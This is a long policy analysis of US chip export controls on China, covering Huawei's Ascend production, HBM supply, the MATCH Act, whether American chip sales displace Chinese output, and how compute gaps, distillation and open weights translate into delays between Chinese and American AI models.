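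Packaging joins the processor dies and the memory into one device. It is a relative strength for China, whose companies have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades, but Huawei will soon need more from them. It wants its 2028 chip to be four times as fast as the 950, while SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors in the same area. Most of the gain has to come from using larger dies or putting more of them in each package, which means each packaging failure wastes more good parts. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030.

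Weak software reduces what customers get out of Huawei's chips, though it does not limit how many Huawei makes. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei says it wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Chinese developers now have strong reasons to help fix CANN's faults, so the software gap could close faster than the manufacturing gap.

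### The controls on tools and memory

The American controls affect most of these stages. Since October 2022 BIS has required licences for American machines going to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and it restricts what Americans may do to support those factories. The Netherlands and Japan added their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM itself, with a threshold low enough to cover every generation then in production.

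Export controls on the equipment used to make HBM differ between countries. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches narrow vertical channels through each layer of memory and fills them with metal. According to Epoch AI's survey of the equipment, the American company Lam Research faces controls on its etching machines for this step, while Japan's Tokyo Electron does not. No country controls the machines that bond the layers together. American firms complain that they lose sales to competitors in allied countries and that China gets the tools anyway.

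The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, is meant to close such gaps. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists a ban on selling the most essential tools anywhere in China, including at least DUV immersion machines (the most capable kind of DUV) and equipment for etching at very low temperatures. The ban would also cover factories that make older chips. That matters because a licence for one factory is hard to enforce if the buyer can use the same machine to make something else.

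The original bill also singled out five Chinese chip companies for restrictions and gave allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If they did not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over more foreign-made tools that contain or depend on American technology.

After allies and American companies objected, the sponsors removed some of the restrictions. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later version kept the nationwide limit on DUV immersion machines. ASML, which dominates that market, gets about a fifth of its revenue from China. The Dutch trade minister left for Washington in December to try to stop the bill, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a senator's warning that the bill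 might be delayed until 2027.

That warning now looks out of date. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire told them that the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. Edaily's *美NDAA 반도체 3법…삼전닉스 中공장은 예외* (2026) says that existing foreign-owned factories in China can qualify for an exemption, and expects this to protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants.

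The act would have little effect on Huawei's output in 2027, because SMIC and CXMT would keep the machines they have. It could matter a good deal by 2028 or 2029, because CXMT needs lithography and etching tools to expand, and Epoch AI is relying on that expansion when it expects the memory shortage to ease.

### Joining many slow chips

A national total counts two chips with a TPP of 8,000 as equal to one with a TPP of 16,000. That is fair if the chips handle separate requests, but less so if they train a single large model together. McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, "You can aggregate large numbers of worse chips to a point."

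Huawei is good at connecting many chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs with optical links, and every chip can communicate at full speed at the same time. Its TPP is about 4.6 million, against 2.6 million for Nvidia's system of 72 B200s. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia one about 145, so Huawei's uses more than twice as much power for the same computing. China can probably supply the extra power more easily than most countries, since it builds power stations quickly.

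The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Its TPP would be 65.5 million, equal to about 4,100 H200s and twice that of DeepSeek's cluster for V3. At this size Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data crossing the system shares connections that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but has not published how fast the two halves of the system can exchange data, which a buyer would need to know to predict training speed.

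A cluster with more chips also has more frequent failures. If each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, a SuperPoD would lose one about every six hours. Matching its TPP with B300s would take about 1,200 chips, and one would fail every 41 hours. After a failure, the operator usually has to restart the training run from the last saved copy, unless the software can work around the missing chip. The optical links and switches also fail.

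These systems are better suited to running models than to training them. Many recent models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Huawei can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip holds a small share of the model and mostly exchanges very short messages. For such messages, the delay in sending each one matters more than how much data the links can carry per second. A Chinese company with a SuperPoD may therefore get close to the full 4,100 H200 equivalents from it when serving customers, but considerably less when training a new model.

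## Do American chip sales slow China's own chip industry, or do controls speed it up?

American chip sales probably take very few orders from Chinese chipmakers in 2026, because Chinese factories can sell nearly everything they make. Sales could slow the industry more in later years, once its output catches up with demand, or if they keep Chinese developers on American software. These effects are mostly untested because Beijing has been turning the chips away.

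### The case for selling and the reply

Jensen Huang has argued for years that American companies should compete in China. He told a podcaster in April 2026 that giving up that market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. In written evidence to the Senate in December, he said the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country.

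The argument relies heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company with years of CUDA code has good reason to keep buying Nvidia chips. When a Chinese company does so, Huawei misses out on revenue and on the practice of fixing that customer's problems. David Sacks defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, and *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from René Haas, head of the British chip designer Arm, that controls can force "other ecosystems to grow up".

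Advocates of selling chips to China also say that the revenue pays for American research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning that Chinese firms will "design out" American parts, leaving American firms with less to spend on research. This argument is weak for Nvidia, which has plenty of money for research without more sales to China. In the quarter to July 2026, it had revenue of $96.2 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $54 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, were only $8.2 billion. It forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter without counting on any data-centre chip sales to China.

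Smaller suppliers may feel the loss more. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites New York Fed research showing that affected American firms lost revenue, profit, bank credit and jobs after the October 2022 rule. They dropped Chinese customers and did not find new ones. But another CSIS paper, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, compared affected and unaffected companies among the 30 in a leading index of chip stocks and found no harm to innovation. It used the index as it stood in September 2024, so its sample consists of large, successful firms and would miss any company that the controls had hurt badly enough to drop out.

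Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers are short of equipment and memory, and already have more customers than they can serve. In a December 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Moolenaar credits the controls on equipment and HBM with keeping SMIC and CXMT from making key components at scale. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity. On this view, if American chip sales take a customer from Huawei, Huawei will sell its chips to another customer instead.

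Supporters of the controls say that China will back its own chip industry whatever the US does. China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the main US controls.

### How much Chinese output does one American chip displace?

The two sides disagree about *d*, the Chinese chip output lost for each American chip sold, with both measured in H200 equivalents. In principle, *d* could be measured. As with the displacement of smuggled chips, a sale leaves China with less compute only if *d* is above 1.

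In any one year, Chinese output is the smaller of two numbers:

output = min(capacity, demand − American chips sold)

The table applies this to three hypothetical years. China wants 3 million chips in each of them and American companies sell it 900,000.

| Chinese capacity | Output without American sales | Output with American sales | Lost per American chip (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 0 |
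| 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,100,000 | 0.44 |
| 3,500,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,100,000 | 1 |

At the lowest capacity in the table, Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, so customers who cannot get American chips only add to the backlog. At the highest, each American chip sold displaces the sale of a Chinese one. Because demand for compute is growing fast, rising capacity alone does not move China down the table toward that second case.

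China in 2026 looks like the first row. Huawei said in September that it could not meet demand, and prices also fit. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Prices are weaker evidence than Huawei's statement because buyers may be paying for Nvidia's software and training speed, which a larger supply of Huawei's Ascend chips would not give them.

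That difference between training and running models matters for *d*. An H200 bought for training competes with few Chinese chips, because Huawei's are poor at training, but a chip for running models competes directly with Huawei's 950PR. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list price, the orders total more than $35 billion, almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper products in its one strong quarter. These cards are probably more useful for running models than for training large ones. If they arrive, they could take more business from Huawei than the H200 does, although the debate in Washington has been almost entirely about the H200.

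Even if *d* were 1, the H200s that have entered mainland China would have made little difference. Grunewald estimates that there are about 40,000, which is under 4% of the 1.1 million H200 equivalents that Chinese companies will make in 2026.

### Learning, investment and software

Sales could also hurt Chinese chipmakers in ways that a single year's output would not reveal.

Manufacturers learn by making things, and their unit costs often fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. Suppose that percentage is 20% and Chinese companies have made 3 million chips. If they make another 3 million next year, their unit costs fall by 20%. If American sales cut next year's output to 2 million, unit costs fall by about 15%. Losing a third of a year's production would slow the learning but not stop it. American sales wouldn't slow it if Chinese factories still ran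 at full capacity.

Investment in China's chip industry depends on whether investors expect Nvidia to be selling freely in China several years from now. CXMT's new production lines, for example, will serve customers in 2028 and later. Few Chinese investors can expect free sales by then, because Washington stopped the H20 and released it within three months, and Congress is about to restrict sales by law. One batch of H200s does little to change their minds. To discourage investment, the United States would have to credibly promise to keep selling good chips for years, but no administration can bind the next one.

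American competition might still push down the price of Huawei's chips even while Huawei sells all of them. Huawei reportedly expects $12 billion from AI chips this year. A 20% price cut would cost it $2.4 billion, about a tenth of its yearly research spending across all its businesses. Beijing could cover the loss.

The software argument is the strongest because it holds even when *d* is 0. Huawei will sell its chips either way, but it matters who buys them. If DeepSeek and Alibaba can get Nvidia chips, their best engineers write for CUDA, and Huawei's platform is left with customers who are less able to find and fix its faults. Without Nvidia chips, those engineers have to get Huawei's Ascend chips working.

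But the controls have not cut Chinese developers off from CUDA, because they can rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. And a developer that trains a model on Nvidia chips may still have to adapt it to run on Huawei's. Beijing seems to want this split between training and running models. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that officials would allow limited H200 purchases for training while telling companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. Huawei would then gain experience in running models, which its chips do better than training, and the H200s would help its customers produce those models.

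### What Beijing did with the H20 and the H200

Some Chinese customers received licences for Nvidia's H20 after Washington relented in July 2025, but Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter, Fortune (2025) reported, though it sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere. H20 sales were only about $50 million the next quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, which attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. That was less than 0.1% of Nvidia's $57 billion total revenue for the quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

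The H200 is a much better chip, but at first it sold no better. In late February 2026, more than two months after President Trump's announcement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it, but none had received a chip, and deliveries were still minimal in July.

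Beijing had begun to relent that month. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of American chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts described this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

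In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators told them to keep the rest outside the mainland, in places such as Hong Kong, to help domestic chipmakers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters.

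The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $16 billion, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 89,000 chips. Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales yet, or the sources may have been wrong. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not say why or for how long.

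If the stockpile is close to that size, Beijing is keeping out chips equal to more than half of China's own output for the year. This does not help Huawei make more chips in 2026, since it already sells all it can produce. Beijing must therefore have other reasons, such as demand in later years, the habits of Chinese programmers or its bargaining position with Washington. It has also questioned the H20's security. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. That fits its behaviour, but the exceptions for training show that the preference has limits.

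Chinese companies and their government want different things. The companies reportedly ordered 2 million H200s and 3 million graphics cards. Huang is therefore right that many Chinese developers would choose Nvidia if they could, but so far he has been wrong to expect that American permission would be enough.

This also weakens the complaint that US controls protect Huawei from American competition. In 2026, Beijing's import permits already protect Huawei from the H200. If Washington dropped every condition on that chip, Huawei would lose few customers unless Beijing changed its policy too.

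None of this shows what would have happened without the controls. Before 2022 Beijing let Chinese companies buy A100s freely, even while it was subsidising its own chipmakers. By the time it turned away the H200, it had seen Washington cut off one Nvidia chip after another. If China had never lost its supply, it might have kept importing, with Huawei as a distant second choice. The H200 is also an older chip, offered with a 25% charge and under a licence that Washington can withdraw, so Beijing's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to an unrestricted supply of Nvidia's best chips.

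### Studies of Chinese firms under controls

Export controls can hurt Chinese companies that need American products and help those that make competing ones. Huawei experiences both effects, because it cannot buy the best chipmaking services but faces less competition from Nvidia. Most research covers the Entity List and mainly measures the harm to companies that lose access to American products.

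*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare how firms changed after the United States listed them with how unlisted firms changed over the same time. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, and most of these effects lasted. It did not significantly affect solvency, so firms shrank but on average survived. The study could not detect whether listed firms moved business to new, unlisted companies. If many did, the true losses were smaller.

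Studies disagree about whether sanctions lead Chinese firms to spend more on research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that publicly listed Chinese manufacturers' research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after they went on the Entity List, partly because of government subsidies. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity. Researchers also disagree about whether firms file more or fewer patents after going on the Entity List.

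Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while spending falls, as long as revenue falls faster. If a firm's revenue fell by 58% and its research intensity rose by 16.58%, its research spending would be 0.42 × 1.1658, or 49% of what it was. The two studies used different firms, so this probably did not happen to the average company, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that sanctions make Chinese firms "invest more".

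*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared technologies under American restrictions with others and found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields. Chinese firms also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States. Chinese engineers can still read American patents published elsewhere, so the fall in American filings probably overstates the knowledge they lost.

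The trade effects are clearer. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, analysed monthly trade from January 2018 to September 2023 and found that the October 2022 rule significantly reduced American exports of processors and chipmaking equipment to China. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a Korean study, found a 32.5% drop in China's imports of chipmaking equipment, while Dutch exports to China rose. Chinese toolmakers presumably gained customers. The controls may well have had opposite effects on two parts of China's chip industry, speeding up toolmaking while slowing the factories that need the tools.

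### The 2007 rule on military uses

The best evidence that controls can spur industry in the country they target comes from an earlier American rule. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain civilian products when the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The rule made many exporters nervous enough to avoid doubtful sales.

BIS's draft controls covered 77 product categories, but it removed 18 after public comments and a review. Liu and colleagues used this change to compare Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 remaining categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the dropped categories. They followed both groups until 2013.

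| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled products | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Imports of those products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361%, while their other applications did not rise significantly. These suppliers had just lost American competitors, so their situation most resembles Huawei's, and the result supports Huang and Sacks.

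It gives them only limited support. BIS kept the products with the most military value and dropped those that China could easily get elsewhere, so the two groups differed from the start. China's government had also launched a 15-year science plan in 2006 and may have favoured the same military technologies. The study adjusts for earlier growth and for conditions in each county, and gets similar results with other methods, but cannot fully rule this out.

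Patents also record attempts, whether or not they succeed. The firms were still importing 55.4% less of the controlled products from all countries, and the study does not show that Chinese versions were as good. A larger difference from today is that the 2007 rule let firms buy most of what they needed to develop substitutes. The United States and its allies now also restrict the machines for making advanced chips, so even if a Huawei engineer patents a better memory design, CXMT still needs etching tools to produce it.

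After China cut its rare earth exports in 2010, innovation and exports surged in the industries outside China that used them, according to research cited by Albertson and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also mention Napoleonic France, where a trade blockade helped mechanised cotton spinning take hold. But French workshops could already build spinning machines, whereas nobody in China can yet build an EUV lithography machine for commercial production, so a protected market may take much longer to have the same effect there.

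### "China cannot catch up" and "China will catch up anyway"

Officials have used both claims, sometimes for the same policy. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in 2024 that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that the controls were working. The Trump administration at first estimated Huawei's output at 200,000 chips a year, then justified the H200 sales by predicting that output would reach a few million. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and witnesses argued that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI but warned against selling it more chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said at the hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over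 Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

The witnesses' position is consistent, because a lack of chips can itself put a country behind. The two claims are also compatible if they refer to different dates, or if China can design good chips but cannot make many of them. Someone who thinks China will catch up only if it gets better tools can accept both claims, and would focus mostly on controlling the tools.

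The administration's two arguments are harder to defend together. It said that H200 sales would add little because Huawei would soon make similar chips in quantity, and that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But if Chinese buyers can get plenty of equivalent chips, they depend on Nvidia only for its software, CUDA. That dependence is possible, but the number of chips Huawei can make is not evidence for it.

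Whether chip sales could reduce China's compute also depends on how much China is forecast to produce. If all 879,868 chips BIS had approved by May were H200s and all of them arrived, the sales would have to prevent at least as much later Chinese production for China to end up with less compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H200 equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM. The sales would therefore have to eliminate 88% of that year's output, or 29% a year for three years at the same level, and neither is plausible. On Epoch AI's very optimistic assumptions, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H200 equivalents in 2030, and preventing 5% to 7% of that year's output would be enough.

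The case for selling chips to slow Huawei is therefore strongest if China's factories are about to expand enormously, which shortages of chipmaking tools and memory could prevent. Even then, the sales would work only if Beijing let the H200s in, and China would gain their computing power several years before any lost domestic production offset it.

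## If controls must fail in the end, are they worth having?

Controls that China will eventually get around can still be worth having if they delay China long enough and the United States uses the time well. Since 2023, Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. The gap in computing power alone would suggest a much longer lag. The lag is probably shorter because Chinese developers benefit from the same efficiency gains as everyone else and also learn from American models.

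### What "it will leak eventually" can mean

"Fail" could mean that China will get the chips anyway, through smugglers, licences or Huawei's factories. It already has some, but when they arrive matters as much as how many. A Chinese company that gets its first thousand H100s in 2026 has what an American company could buy in 2023. The controls fail in this sense only if chips reach China fast enough to close the gap with a growing American total. Estimates of smuggling and Chinese production do not suggest this will happen soon.

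A different claim is that developers will need fewer chips for the same result. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A capability can spread this way even if no restricted chip crosses the border.

A rival may also gain the capability without the chips that produced it. A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or the rival can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

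Even a free model needs chips to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141. Running one copy therefore takes at least 20 H200s, or in practice three eight-chip servers. Chip controls still limit how many copies of a leaked model a country can run, which matters for cyber operations and disinformation.

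Each of these claims calls for a different response. Better customs checks do not stop downloads, and blocking distillation does nothing about Huawei.

### Turning a compute gap into a delay

Suppose American developers have *r* times as much compute as Chinese developers, and compute on both sides doubles every *d* months. The delay is how long ago the Americans had what the Chinese have now:

delay = *d* × log₂(*r*)

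The logarithm is the number of doublings from 1 to *r*, so if *r* is 8, there are three doublings. The compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months. If *d* is therefore set to 6, the delay is 18 months.

| Compute ratio (*r*) | Delay if *d* is 4 months | Delay if *d* is 6 months | Delay if *d* is 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
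| 8 | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 16 | 16 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Halving the ratio shortens the delay by *d* months, whatever the ratio was. An analyst who overestimates the American advantage by a factor of two therefore overestimates the delay by only one doubling time. When growth slows, the same ratio gives a longer delay, but each month brings less progress.

American compute has historically tripled every year, so a *d* of about 7.6 months is more realistic for the two countries' total compute. If the US had 10 times as much compute as China at the start of 2026, which AI Frontiers considers plausible, the delay was then about 25 months. Selling China the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, which CNAS thought the January rule would allow, would have cut the delay to about 18 months.

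The formula also gives a value for enforcement. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Without them, the ratio would have been 1.5 times as high and the delay about four months longer, if Chinese companies had found no replacements.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

Epoch AI finds that the gap between Chinese and American models has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. It estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it calls this speculative. Two weeks earlier, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 trained with about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. By these estimates, GPT-5 used 14 times as many, which gives a delay of 23 months if *d* is 6. But Qwen3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as the best American models had in March and April, so it was only three or four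 months behind.

Part of the explanation is that algorithms improve along with hardware. If the compute needed for a given result halves every *h* months, and both sides learn of the improvements at the same time, the delay becomes:

delay = log₂(*r*) ÷ (1/*d* + 1/*h*)

Researchers found an *h* of nine months for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Language models seem to have improved at least as fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 took a sixth of the compute of the original GPT-4 from two years earlier and scored 11 points higher. That implies the compute needed halved about every nine months, even without counting the higher score, although DeepSeek may have needed less compute partly because it learned from American models.

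The table adds one influence at a time, which gives a ratio of 8. The twofold saving from copying is an assumption, because nobody has measured it.

| What is improving | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| Compute, doubling every 6 months | 18 months |
| Compute, plus shared algorithms that halve the need every 9 months | 10.8 months |
| Both, plus a twofold saving that only the follower gets, by copying the leader | 7.2 months |

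The last row is close to the observed average, but other combinations would fit just as well. For example, a country with less compute can concentrate it on one or two models, while American companies divide theirs among several competing labs and many customers.

Chinese developers have also used American chips that the controls were meant to deny them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. K3 is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese company can build a leading model without American hardware.

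Pilz and colleagues explain why efficiency can spread a capability without ending the leader's advantage. Better algorithms let a small developer match last year's best model, which they call the access effect. The same algorithms let a large developer do more with its bigger budget, which they call the performance effect. The leader loses this advantage mainly where performance has a ceiling. For example, once two programs read handwritten digits almost perfectly, more compute makes little difference.

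Shared efficiency gains will therefore eventually let China reach any particular capability that a fixed limit was meant to deny it, but they need not end the American lead.

### How large is the gap in 2026?

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those.

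The gap between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, within three points of GPT-5.5. It scored 46% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and 32% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Going by CAISI's overall scores, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times V4's.

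Percentage gaps can therefore mislead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, and Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford figure of 2.7% from earlier in the year. When scores on many tests are near the maximum, a gap of a few percent is compatible with an eight-month lag.

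Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). British and American government testers found a wider gap in hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of about 20. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used those models this way.

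### An early argument that hardware controls are futile

The best-known paper on this side, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, November 2024), predates most of the decisions and models discussed here. It studies Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent had just published along with its training code. Tencent wrote in its notes that it had trained the model on H20s, which were then legal to export to China.

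The researchers also tested how much they could have learned from the code alone. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia's older chips do not support, and direct links between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These details narrowed the candidates to a few recent data-centre chips but could not identify the exact one.

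Tencent had made the most of its chips with well-known techniques. It built the model from specialised sub-networks called experts, did much of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, and used software that spreads a model's data over many chips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was eroding the American advantage and that chipmakers would keep producing chips just below any limit. They suggested that the US government train models on deliberately limited hardware to learn what a foreign laboratory could achieve.

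The paper was right that Nvidia would keep designing chips to just meet the export limit, and its proposed experiment would still be useful. But it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Google developed the shorter number format and Microsoft developed the software for spreading the model across chips, so American developers had the same savings and better chips. The paper compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which were not the strongest American models of the time. It also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the H20's arithmetic speed is only about a seventh of the H100's. That makes Tencent's result more impressive than the paper suggests, but it also means Tencent needed far more chips to get it.

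A later paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calls export controls a "sturdy backbone" and proposes to strengthen them with firmware, the software built into a chip. A chip that moved to an unauthorised place or failed to renew its licence would slow down or switch off. That would make smuggled chips less useful but would not affect efficient algorithms or published models. Firmware locks would also have to be hard to remove. Gupta and colleagues describe how a small American company rewrote Nvidia's driver for a gaming card and restored the direct chip-to-chip links that Nvidia had disabled.

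### The dispute over distillation

Distillation saves compute because one model can generate the answer to a difficult problem once, and a developer can then use that answer many times to train other models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers in Shanghai did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models.

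In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

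Recent delays suggest that distillation is at least an important factor in Chinese AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026), a Reuters report, says these safeguards have helped delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, which was planned for November. Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Safeguards at two companies therefore have a limited effect as long as others offer models that are nearly as good.

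Z.ai can also make progress without a larger model. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to Z.ai, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower needs a stronger model to learn from and usually has to wait for its release. According to Reuters, distillation also cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, Chinese models' short lag is weak evidence of whether chip controls work. The controls may be holding back the part of Chinese development that depends on compute while distillation compensates.

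The November rule on renting chips will provide better evidence. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months. All this comes from unnamed insiders. Safeguards against distillation also tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to say how much of any delay the chip rule caused.

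Publishing weights spreads a capability further than distillation does. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, criminals and other governments have it too. A control that delays Chinese developers may therefore also delay everyone who relies on their models.

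### When is a delay worth having?

A delay is valuable if somebody uses it well, and the clearest case is defence against hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. If an attacker is 18 months behind, defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before the attacker finds them. A seven-month lag gives them less time, and organisations are often slow to install repairs.

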